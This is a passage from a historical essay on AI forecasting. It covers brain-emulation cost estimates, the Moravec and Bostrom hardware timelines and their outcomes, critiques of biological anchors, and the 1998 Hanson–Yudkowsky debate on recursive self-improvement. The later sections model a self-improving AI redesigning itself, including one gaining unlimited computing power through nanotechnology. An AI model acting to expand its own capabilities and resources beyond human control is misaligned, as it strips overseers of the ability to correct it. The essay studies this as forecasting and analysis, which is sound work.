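| 8 | Also proteins and the states of their complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

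At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's cells into 10^15 compartments. Each compartment takes about 1,000 operations to update and needs 10,000 updates a second, so the whole brain needs 10^22 operations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom then extrapolated the growth in computing power per dollar, which had been tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion to spend could have its machine 11 years sooner than one with $1 million on the supercomputer trend, or 19 years sooner on the other.

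Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century, and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On the slower trend, a million-dollar machine would not be ready until 2068 and a billion-dollar one until 2049, so the conclusion requires either the faster trend or a billion-dollar project. The years in the table are only for the computer. They thought that scanning whole brains and working out what cells do from the images were much harder to forecast, because few people worked on these problems and there was little commercial demand.

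Their analysis also complicates Hanson's picture of a market. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, emulations of increasingly complex animals will give society some warning, and money will largely determine the pace. But if the last obstacle is scanning resolution or the modeling of cells, powerful computers will already exist when somebody overcomes it. Emulation could then jump suddenly from simple brains to human ones, and "relatively small computers and projects" might be enough to achieve it.

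### Would brain-inspired AI come first?

Hans Moravec disagreed with this forecast because he thought other methods would be faster than uploading. In *The Age of Robots*, written in 1993, he called direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining a working brain in detail is tedious, and expected robotics to bring the quickest progress on the hardest problems.

A more damaging objection is that research on uploading would produce AI before it produced an upload. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* sets out this objection in detail. Long before researchers can emulate a whole brain, they will be able to emulate parts or aspects of one. If these include the way the brain learns, AI developers can borrow the method and ignore the rest, such as the memories and personality that make an upload a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom largely accepted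 this possibility, writing that developers could probably use a high-level understanding of the brain to make AI, and that an efficient simulation of the cortex's small circuits and learning rules might also help.

The comparison with porting in Hanson's 1994 article implies an answer. Researchers could learn how each unit behaves while remaining, in his words, "ignorant about larger brain organization", just as someone can know what every instruction in a programming language does without knowing how to write a great program. Hanson expected people to understand the brain's organization eventually, and he thought this would end the age of uploads. But he thought that age might last a long time first, at least as fast uploads experienced it.

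Hanson's answer is good if intelligence depends mostly on how evolution arranged the brain's parts, but much weaker if it comes mostly from a simple learning rule applied on a large scale. An emulation must include the rule for how synapses change with experience, so in that case researchers following Hanson's method would discover the key to intelligence early. The comparison to porting software also understates how hard emulation is, because a programmer porting software already knows the language it is written in, while neuroscientists have to discover the brain's.

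Some critics accepted that uploads might come first but thought the uploads would invent AI almost at once. They imagined a million uploaded researchers, each a hundred times better than average and running a million times faster than a human. This team would do a hundred billion times as much work as the field's thousand existing researchers, and would make three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, that a mind running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. The imagined team would be as productive as a trillion humans or more, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford it, so there could be a whole era of uploads before AI. This seems a strong reply, but it doesn't address the objection about partial emulation, which concerns what happens before the first upload.

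### Brain mapping and emulation in 2025 and 2026

Scanning and computing, two of Hanson's three technologies, have advanced a long way, but a lack of data still holds back the third, models of living brain cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field seventeen years after the roadmap. The table gives its figures for wiring maps detailed enough to show individual synapses, and for how many neurons researchers can record at once in a living animal.

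| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About 50% |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, human checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimeter of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million, or 1% |
| Human | 1 cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in clinical settings |

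In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain wrote that mapping one is "not yet possible". An earlier fly map took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

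Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that each neuron cost $16,500 to map in the first worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Much of the saving came from AI programs that trace neurons through the images, so AI is helping to map brains well before any map has produced an upload. The images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed an estimate of one zettabyte, and expected that much storage to cost $1 million no earlier than 2043.

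They had also thought the most likely obstacles were raw computing power and money for scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues found that for simulations of mammal brains, memory and the connections between processors now matter more than processing speed. Missing data is a deeper problem, because a wiring map comes from a dead brain and shows little of the chemistry that determines how strongly each cell responds. To fill that gap, researchers need recordings from the same animal while it was alive, which they rarely have. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every spike visible. This is a problem for Hanson's claim that modeling the units would be the tractable part.

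A dispute in March 2026 showed how far researchers were from uploading even a fly. Michael Andregg, chief executive of the startup Eon Systems, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding beside a flickering model of its brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team connected an existing model of about 140,000 highly simplified neurons to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, software read a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain (a real fly has more than a thousand) and passed on instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The model largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

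*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk forward) could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. The demonstration therefore could not show whether the copied wiring was doing anything useful. Carboncopies, a brain-emulation foundation, called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

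Few of the investors Hanson expected have appeared. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It remains unclear whether such a model is feasible and what it would be useful for.

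## Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom: dating superintelligence by computer speed

Hanson's case for uploads required progress in scanning and cell modeling as well as in computers, but other forecasters looked mainly at computers. They extended the trend in computer speed until it matched an estimate of the brain's power, as the Extropian FAQ did, and then allowed some time for software. A machine that matches the estimate has brain-equivalent hardware, even if no one knows how to make it think. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University was the best-known user of this method, and Vinge took his dates largely from him. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, used the method to make a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033.

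### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec came to the subject through robot vision. In the 1970s he was a student at Stanford's AI laboratory, whose founder, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that computer vision had convinced him otherwise. The laboratory's computer took seconds to process each of the million points in a single camera image once, and hours to fully match the views from two eyes, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second.

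Moravec (1998) estimated how much more power a machine would need in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which scientists understand better than most of the brain. Engineers have also written programs that do similar work. The retina's output travels down about a million nerve fibers, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes about 10 million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

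The jump from retina to brain is the weakest step, because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina. By Moravec's figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume would lower the estimate to 10^12. He preferred volume because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, and should get as much computing as it can out of each cubic centimeter.

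Moravec checked his result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions on each position. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent, for chess, to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. This is a weak test, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a thousandth might have seemed plausible too.

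Moravec's estimate is for a machine that does what the brain does, which is much less demanding than copying a brain. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of groups of a thousand neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figure for emulating individual neurons and their connections was 10,000 times higher.

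### The forecasts of 1988 and 1998

Over twenty years, Moravec published three estimates of the brain's computing power, each ten times higher than the one before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he described how the estimates changed.

| Year published | Operations per second | Basis | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain | A million linked microprocessors, after a ten-year crash program |
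| 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | A $10,000 computer, about 2028 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 computer, in the 2020s |

The 1988 figures come from Moravec's book *Mind Children*, which also forecast a $10 million supercomputer of the required power before 2010. Ten years later, his forecast called for ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price, but the predicted date hardly changed because the cost of computing had fallen faster than he had expected.

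In the 1998 paper, Moravec wrote that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and about every twelve months by the late 1990s. An individual AI program could then use about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes between seventeen and eighteen doublings, which would end in 2016 if each took twelve months, 2024 if each took eighteen months, and 2033 if each took two years. Engineers had been predicting the end of this progress since the mid-1970s, and Moravec thought the predictions made in the 1990s would prove as wrong as the earlier ones.

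Moravec expected supercomputers to get there much sooner. The best of them could already do a few million MIPS, and their successors of about 2008 would be more than powerful enough. But he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

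Moravec also used computing power to explain AI's poor record. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers moved from multimillion-dollar mainframes to $10,000 workstations as money grew scarce and the number of research groups increased. A typical AI program therefore still had about 1 MIPS, barely the power of an insect's brain. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive cars across the country.

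Moravec was less consistent about when humanlike machines would arrive than about when hardware would match the brain. In the 1998 preface, he described four generations of robots, with abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. Each generation would last a decade, so the sequence would take about forty years, until 2038. In the paper, he compared progress to a flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess, and would cover the highest peaks, such as social interaction, within another half century. Replying to a commentator the same year, he wrote of "AI around 2020". He admitted that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

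Moravec expected companies to do most of the development, and his forecast included no secret project or single breakthrough. He predicted that small home robots would go on sale by about 2005 and general-purpose ones by 2010, and that the profits would pay for a robot industry larger than the information industry of the 1990s.

### Did computing power set the pace?

The journal published comments on the paper together with Moravec's replies. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because progress in them seemed to be limited by processing power, and had instead chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how much knowledge a program contained. Faster computers might do little for those problems.

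Hanson also asked whether Moravec would give all the computers to a few researchers and fire the rest, since Moravec's theory implied that this would speed up progress. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer and the cost of computing halves every year. They each reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If all but ten are fired and the money saved buys supercomputers for those who remain, the ten reach that level in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. This concedes a good deal to Hanson, because it means that progress also depends on how many experiments people can carry out, for which Moravec had no trend line.

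Wlodzislaw Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence, called speed "just one necessary condition". He recalled that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences a second its machines would make, and that not much came of it. Moravec replied that a mouse could hardly achieve human intelligence, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human's, and that AI had been short of power by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good reason to think AI needed more computing power, but Duch had already called speed necessary.

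In a comment published alongside Hanson's, Anders Sandberg questioned Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He argued that the retina is flat and highly specialized, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. Sandberg divided the cortex into 10^8 columns of about 100 neurons, with each column connected to 1% of the others. This gives 10^14 links and, at 100 spikes a second, 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and that his number could be wrong in either direction. However, a strength of his method is that a hundredfold error moves the date by only seven to ten years, as long as computers keep doubling in power every twelve to eighteen months.

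### Bostrom's upper and lower estimates

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) required a superintelligence to outdo the best human minds in wisdom and social skills as well as in science. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community did not count, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

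Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as a lower estimate of the computing power needed, and calculated an upper estimate from the brain's neurons and synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each. Signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, and he assumed that each signal carries 5 bits. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. He thought the true value could be much lower, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise.

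The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom calculated when its successors would match the brain if speeds doubled every twelve or every eighteen months.

| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | About 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom) | About 17 | 2015 | 2024 |

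The dates in the bottom row fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. They all fall after about 2012, and Bostrom wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond then. He thought new chip technologies would probably keep it going, but that is a separate and less certain argument.

These dates are for the world's best supercomputers, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines of the same power. The slowest case, 2024 plus ten years, ends in 2034. He guessed that the necessary knowledge of the brain might be available by 2012, so in most of his cases software would not cause the delay. He never wrote out the full calculation, but it fits his conclusion that there was a case for expecting superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century".

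Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly. Even without better software, a computer twice as fast would let the AI think twice as fast. AIs could copy skills from one another without repeating the training, and funding would rise sharply once machines reached the human level. He did not predict who would build superintelligence. Every step toward it would bring profits or military advantages, and there was no natural place to stop, so he thought people would probably build it even if nobody could guarantee its safety.

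### Why Bostrom expected learning to work

Bostrom had little hope for systems such as CYC, a huge collection of facts and rules that a team had been entering by hand for more than a decade. He wanted machines to learn as children do, by interacting with adults and objects. Besides fast hardware, this would require the right learning rules, a suitable initial network, and sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already supply.

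Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that scientists were close to knowing them. The usual method for training artificial neural networks was backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the network's error. Bostrom wrote that it worked for up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and that it needed more detailed feedback than the real world provides. He thought Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, might scale better, though it would need help from other methods such as learning from reward. Developers trained the large language models of the 2020s with backpropagation, so Bostrom was wrong about that method, but he was right that learning would go further than entering knowledge by hand.

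Bostrom worried more about the starting network. If each human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, researchers would have a huge amount to discover. He gave several reasons to doubt this. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species, and humans pulled ahead of other apes too quickly for evolution to have added much new detail to the brain. Whales lack comparable language despite having larger cortices than humans, but Bostrom answered that a very simple difference could explain this, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships.

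This evidence suggests that there may be few principles to discover, but even a few can take a long time to find. Bostrom called his figure of fifteen years "a wild guess". He supported it mainly by noting that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and had since made great progress. In an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom (1997) also asserted that nanotechnology would quickly lead to superintelligence, but he left that line out of the 1998 revision.

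### The postscripts, 1998 to 2008

Bostrom added four postscripts over the next ten years. In the first two he reported that hardware was on schedule or slightly ahead. IBM was working on Blue Gene, a computer that was supposed to pass 10^15 operations a second around 2005. He also proposed a better measure of progress, the amount of computing power that a fixed sum such as $100 million would buy.

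In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, from the same year as the second postscript, Bostrom (2000) claimed more cautiously that human-level AI might well appear within fifty years. He now assumed that computer speed doubled every two years, but still expected supercomputers to reach his upper estimate before 2019. That date follows only if the calculation starts from Blue Gene's planned speed. By October 2005, the machine actually built, Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, about a quarter of the planned speed. Starting from there, the same calculation gives 2023.

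Bostrom noted in the third postscript that Blue Gene/L had nevertheless passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but he reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. A new Swiss project, Blue Brain, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail. Simulating a whole brain this way would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a hundred times Bostrom's own upper figure. He thought success would provide hard evidence that human intelligence needed no more computing power than this.

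In the final postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that one could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. This is consistent with the original wording, but many readers of the 1998 paper must have thought he was more confident.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

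Supercomputers arrived on time or early for all three brain estimates.

| Operations per second | Forecast for supercomputers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Before 2010 (Moravec, 1988) | Reached by 2004, for about $6 million |
| 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 (Bostrom) | Passed by October 2005 |
| 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 (Bostrom) | Passed by 2021 |

Moravec reported that the $6 million machine was a set of 1,100 Macintosh computers connected by Virginia Tech. For the last row, Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) equated ten of Google's "pods" of AI chips with 10^19 operations a second, so a single pod was already well past Bostrom's upper estimate. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) ranked LineShine, in Shenzhen, as the world's fastest supercomputer, at 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second. That is 22 times Bostrom's rounded figure and almost nine times the unrounded one.

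The top speed doubled about every seventeen months between the machine of December 1997 and LineShine, within the range Bostrom assumed. It doubled about every thirteen months until Blue Gene/L and about every nineteen months after it. These records for single machines can also rise because somebody builds a bigger computer (LineShine has nearly 14 million processor cores), so they do not settle Moravec's main forecast, which is for a $1,000 computer and has a deadline of 2030.

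Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, although the best supercomputers have had the brain's processing power for more than twenty years by Moravec's estimate and for at least five by Bostrom's.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In an essay written as an imaginary conversation with Moravec and later forecasters, Yudkowsky argued that dates of this kind could never have been reliable. The essay mainly criticized a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had updated the method with several biological estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

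Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Available computing power rises every year and the amount required falls as knowledge grows, so there must eventually be enough, but nobody knows how much is required at any given time. Yudkowsky compared Moravec to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

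Yudkowsky also argued that the brain's computing power is the wrong quantity to compare. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use electricity in very different ways, and presumably use computation in different ways too. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a great many things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. He was confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with less computing power than the brain uses.

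The imaginary Moravec reasonably replies that evolution produced human intelligence blindly with about this much computation, so engineers with the same amount should not find it too hard to produce. Yudkowsky answers that, by that reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility. The real Moravec could have pointed out that hardly any AI researchers had access to a supercomputer in 1988.

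Several commenters thought the essay was unfair to Moravec. Yudkowsky had said that Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano quoted the passage in *Mind Children* that gives 2010 as the date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer. The pseudonymous writer Gwern added that Moravec thought the research could really begin only once hardware was cheap. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have changed the argument by 1998, when the earlier date had begun to look less likely. The critics seem to be right, since Moravec's own summaries of the 1988 book describe its forecast as cheap computers in about forty years.

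The more important disagreement was over how much hardware matters. Carl Shulman replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so hardware probably explained more of the progress and deserved the most attention in a forecast. Vanessa Kosoy objected that no amount of computing power would let a chatbot like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, compete with the language model GPT-3. Mark Xu tried to reconcile the two views with a model in which each method improves with more computing power up to some limit, and new methods help mainly by raising that limit.

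Christiano offered some evidence from chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing. With modern hardware, it could have done so on much less than a thousandth. Hardware had therefore done more to reduce the cost of winning in 1995, but software had contributed more to reaching the standard of 2015, which the old programs could hardly have reached on any computer. This supports both Yudkowsky's claim that a hardware trend cannot provide a date by itself and Shulman's view that a forecaster who ignores the trend discards the best information available.

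Shulman thought Moravec's methods looked "pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". The price of computing had fallen more slowly than Moravec expected, and AI was years behind the forecasts, but the AI boom had come at roughly the level of computing power he had indicated. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) similarly credits Cotra's report, which used a version of Moravec's methods, with predicting the current AI boom.

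Yudkowsky suspected that the biological figures influenced such forecasts less than their authors believed. Charles Platt, whose complaint had led Vinge to name calendar years, had noticed that AI always seemed to be thirty years away. Yudkowsky called this Platt's law and said that Cotra's estimate fit it. Charlie Steiner reviewed a collection of past predictions and found that, since 1994, the predicted date had typically been about 35 years away. The date in Moravec's 1988 forecast was forty years away, and the date in Bostrom's 1997 case was thirty-six years away.

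## The 1998 debate on the Extropians mailing list

Moravec and Bostrom had estimated when machines might match the human brain, but their calculations could not show how quickly much greater intelligence would follow. This became the main question in a debate that Robin Hanson organized in 1998. Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity were too unfocused to examine the idea properly, so he asked people to criticize one version of it, Vernor Vinge's. As Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to write comments. Thirteen did, including Hanson himself. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson had also invited I. J. Good, Moravec, Drexler and Marvin Minsky, but none of them wrote a comment.

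In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He described a sudden speed-up as only a plausible side effect. Hanson thought the speed-up was the part that needed defending. In a post on 7 September, he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might become very hard to imagine in a billion years, but that Vinge was suggesting the same change would probably take a few years once superhuman AI appeared. Hanson said that few people believed this and that he could find no analysis to support it.

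### The argument for runaway speed

The closest thing to a coherent argument that Hanson had seen was in Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which dates from 1996. In the essay, computers double in speed every two years while humans design them, and reach human equivalence around 2035. Computers then take over the research, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the message about nanotechnology that Yudkowsky wrote in the same year. Here the first doubling takes two years instead of eighteen months:

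2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum never exceeds four years, even with infinitely many doublings. At each doubling, the computers' speed is 4/(4 − *t*) times what it was at the start, where *t* is the number of years since they took over. They run at twice their starting speed after two years, four times after three years, and sixteen times after three years and nine months. Their speed becomes infinite after four years, or around 2039.

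No real computer could become infinitely fast, but the series shows how ordinary progress could turn into an explosion once the researchers benefit from their own results. Yudkowsky even called the projection fairly pessimistic, because it assumed the machines would think faster but not better. But it also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought.

### What if each improvement is harder than the last?

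Hanson rejected that assumption. In his comment, he described an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If its productivity rises in proportion to its intelligence and each redesign is equally hard, its intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. But a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so each further 1% may take more work.

Hanson gave no figures, but suppose that the first 1% takes a week and that an engineer who is twice as smart gets twice as much done in a week.

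| Work needed for the next 1% | Time per step | Growth | Twice as smart after | 1,000 times as smart after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Falls by 1% each time | Infinite after 101 weeks | About 51 weeks | About 101 weeks |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Always one week | Exponential | About 70 weeks | About 13 years |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | Rises by 1% each time | Linear | 100 weeks | About 1,900 years |

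The engineer's intelligence grows by a steady 1% a week if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, because the extra ability exactly makes up for the extra work. If difficulty instead rises with the square of intelligence, the engineer gains a fixed amount each week, equal to one hundredth of its original intelligence.

To rule out an explosion, Hanson therefore has to show that improvements get harder at least as fast as the engineer gets smarter. If difficulty rose only with the square root of intelligence, growth would still become infinite, but after about 201 weeks instead of 101.

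Hanson gave examples from history. Teachers cover the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design. He added that a one-time reduction in the cost of thinking would raise the world's output once, but would not necessarily make it grow faster afterwards.

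The chip industry is the most relevant of these examples, because its engineers use its own products. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, described how engineers use each chip to design and simulate a faster one. He saw no reason why this loop should produce anything faster than exponential growth. Yudkowsky later conceded much of this. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time from eighteen months to about seventeen. But the engineers' brains stayed the same throughout, so the example does not show what would happen if the designers themselves improved.

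Hanson also doubted that progress depended simply on processor speed. Economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human neurons got no faster, and computers had since become much faster without much effect on growth. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter. Within a few decades they could make up most of it, and eventually exceed all human brainpower thousands or millions of times over. Hanson found this plausible, but pointed out that computing power would in that case double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

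On 17 September, Yudkowsky called the argument from Moore's law "specious" unless the person making it could describe exactly how engineers would reach a given level. He based his own case on how a particular kind of AI would work. When Hanson criticized the series itself the next day, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it only as an illustration.

### A few large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky saw the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He therefore expected a self-improving AI to get stuck at some points and leap ahead at others. Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights explained most of AI's progress, someone could write them on one page, and anybody who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was far from true, he concluded that AI had to depend on many little insights that took years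 to accumulate.

One of Yudkowsky's examples of a big win was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from it, concluding that researchers had already found most of the big wins. Lenat had gone on to build CYC, a knowledge base entered by hand.

Yudkowsky replied by summarizing five of AI's successes in one sentence each. He described the insight behind neural networks as capturing a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He added that the central idea of general relativity can also be stated in two sentences, though understanding them takes years. He called the theory one large insight into a very complex structure. He considered Lenat wrong because CYC had failed to reach its major goals. The comparison with relativity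 supports Hanson's position almost as much as Yudkowsky's, because an AI would also have to acquire whatever a physics student spends those years learning.

John Clark, another subscriber, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovering them increased astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why the rate would increase that way. The number of insights matters less than how quickly an improving AI could find them, so Clark's question returned the debate to the feedback between an AI's intelligence and its design.

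### Ladders and lists of ideas

Hanson and Yudkowsky kept arguing about this feedback after the official discussion ended. On 24 September Hanson tried to translate Yudkowsky's claim into equations. In them, an AI has computing power *P*, code with a level of optimization *O*, and intelligence *I*. It can spend its time improving any of the three, and the rate of improvement in each depends on the current values of all three. Hanson wanted to know why the rates should rise steeply enough to produce a breakthrough.

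In *AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted the equations. He assumed that an early AI could not design better chips, so *P* would stay constant or double every eighteen months as before. The AI would raise its intelligence until it got stuck, optimize its code until it got stuck again, and alternate between the two. It would stop unless it became smart enough to invent nanotechnology, with which it could build itself almost unlimited computing power.

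Yudkowsky also argued that if the rate of improvement is any reasonable function of the current level, the resulting curve must be "either flat or sharp". This is mathematically wrong, because a constant rate gives a straight line, and a rate proportional to the current level gives ordinary exponential growth, which he mentioned in his next paragraph. He had not relied much on such equations, and two weeks earlier had offered to bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow one of them.

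On 25 September Hanson described a simple model in which an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself. Each idea will either fail or make the AI 10% better. As the AI improves, it can test and implement ideas more quickly. But it tries the most promising ones first, so it has to test more and more ideas to find one that works, and each success takes more effort to implement. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of its problems.

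Yudkowsky was delighted to get "the kind of argument I wanted to hear". He agreed that progress would slow down in this way for an AI at a fixed level of intelligence, but he thought a sufficiently large jump in intelligence would let the AI write a new list. He compared the AI to someone climbing a ladder on which every rung makes the climber's arms longer. The climber gets to the top if it can always reach the next rung, and otherwise it is stuck until a human programmer gives it a boost.

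He thought human progress looked steady because a society contains many levels of ability, from uninspired researchers to the occasional genius. An AI's progress would be more like that of a world in which all physicists had the same mind. They would make no progress toward Newton's theory of gravity until they all became Newtons, and would then stay Newtons until they all became Einsteins.

On 28 September Hanson answered that people and organizations also add new ideas to their lists as they learn, yet this has rarely produced growth faster than exponential. He accepted that an explosion was possible, but wanted an argument that it was likely. This was a fair demand, because the ladder shows how a climb could continue or stop, but not how far apart the rungs are. But Hanson's historical examples are of limited use if an AI, unlike the people and organizations in them, would redesign the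 mind that does the work.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson had listed comparisons, including scientific progress, the growth of cities and the domestication of animals, and asked which ones Yudkowsky accepted as relevant. Yudkowsky answered, "None, of course." He had written a long design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and thought he could reason directly from it.

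### Yudkowsky's dates and allegiance

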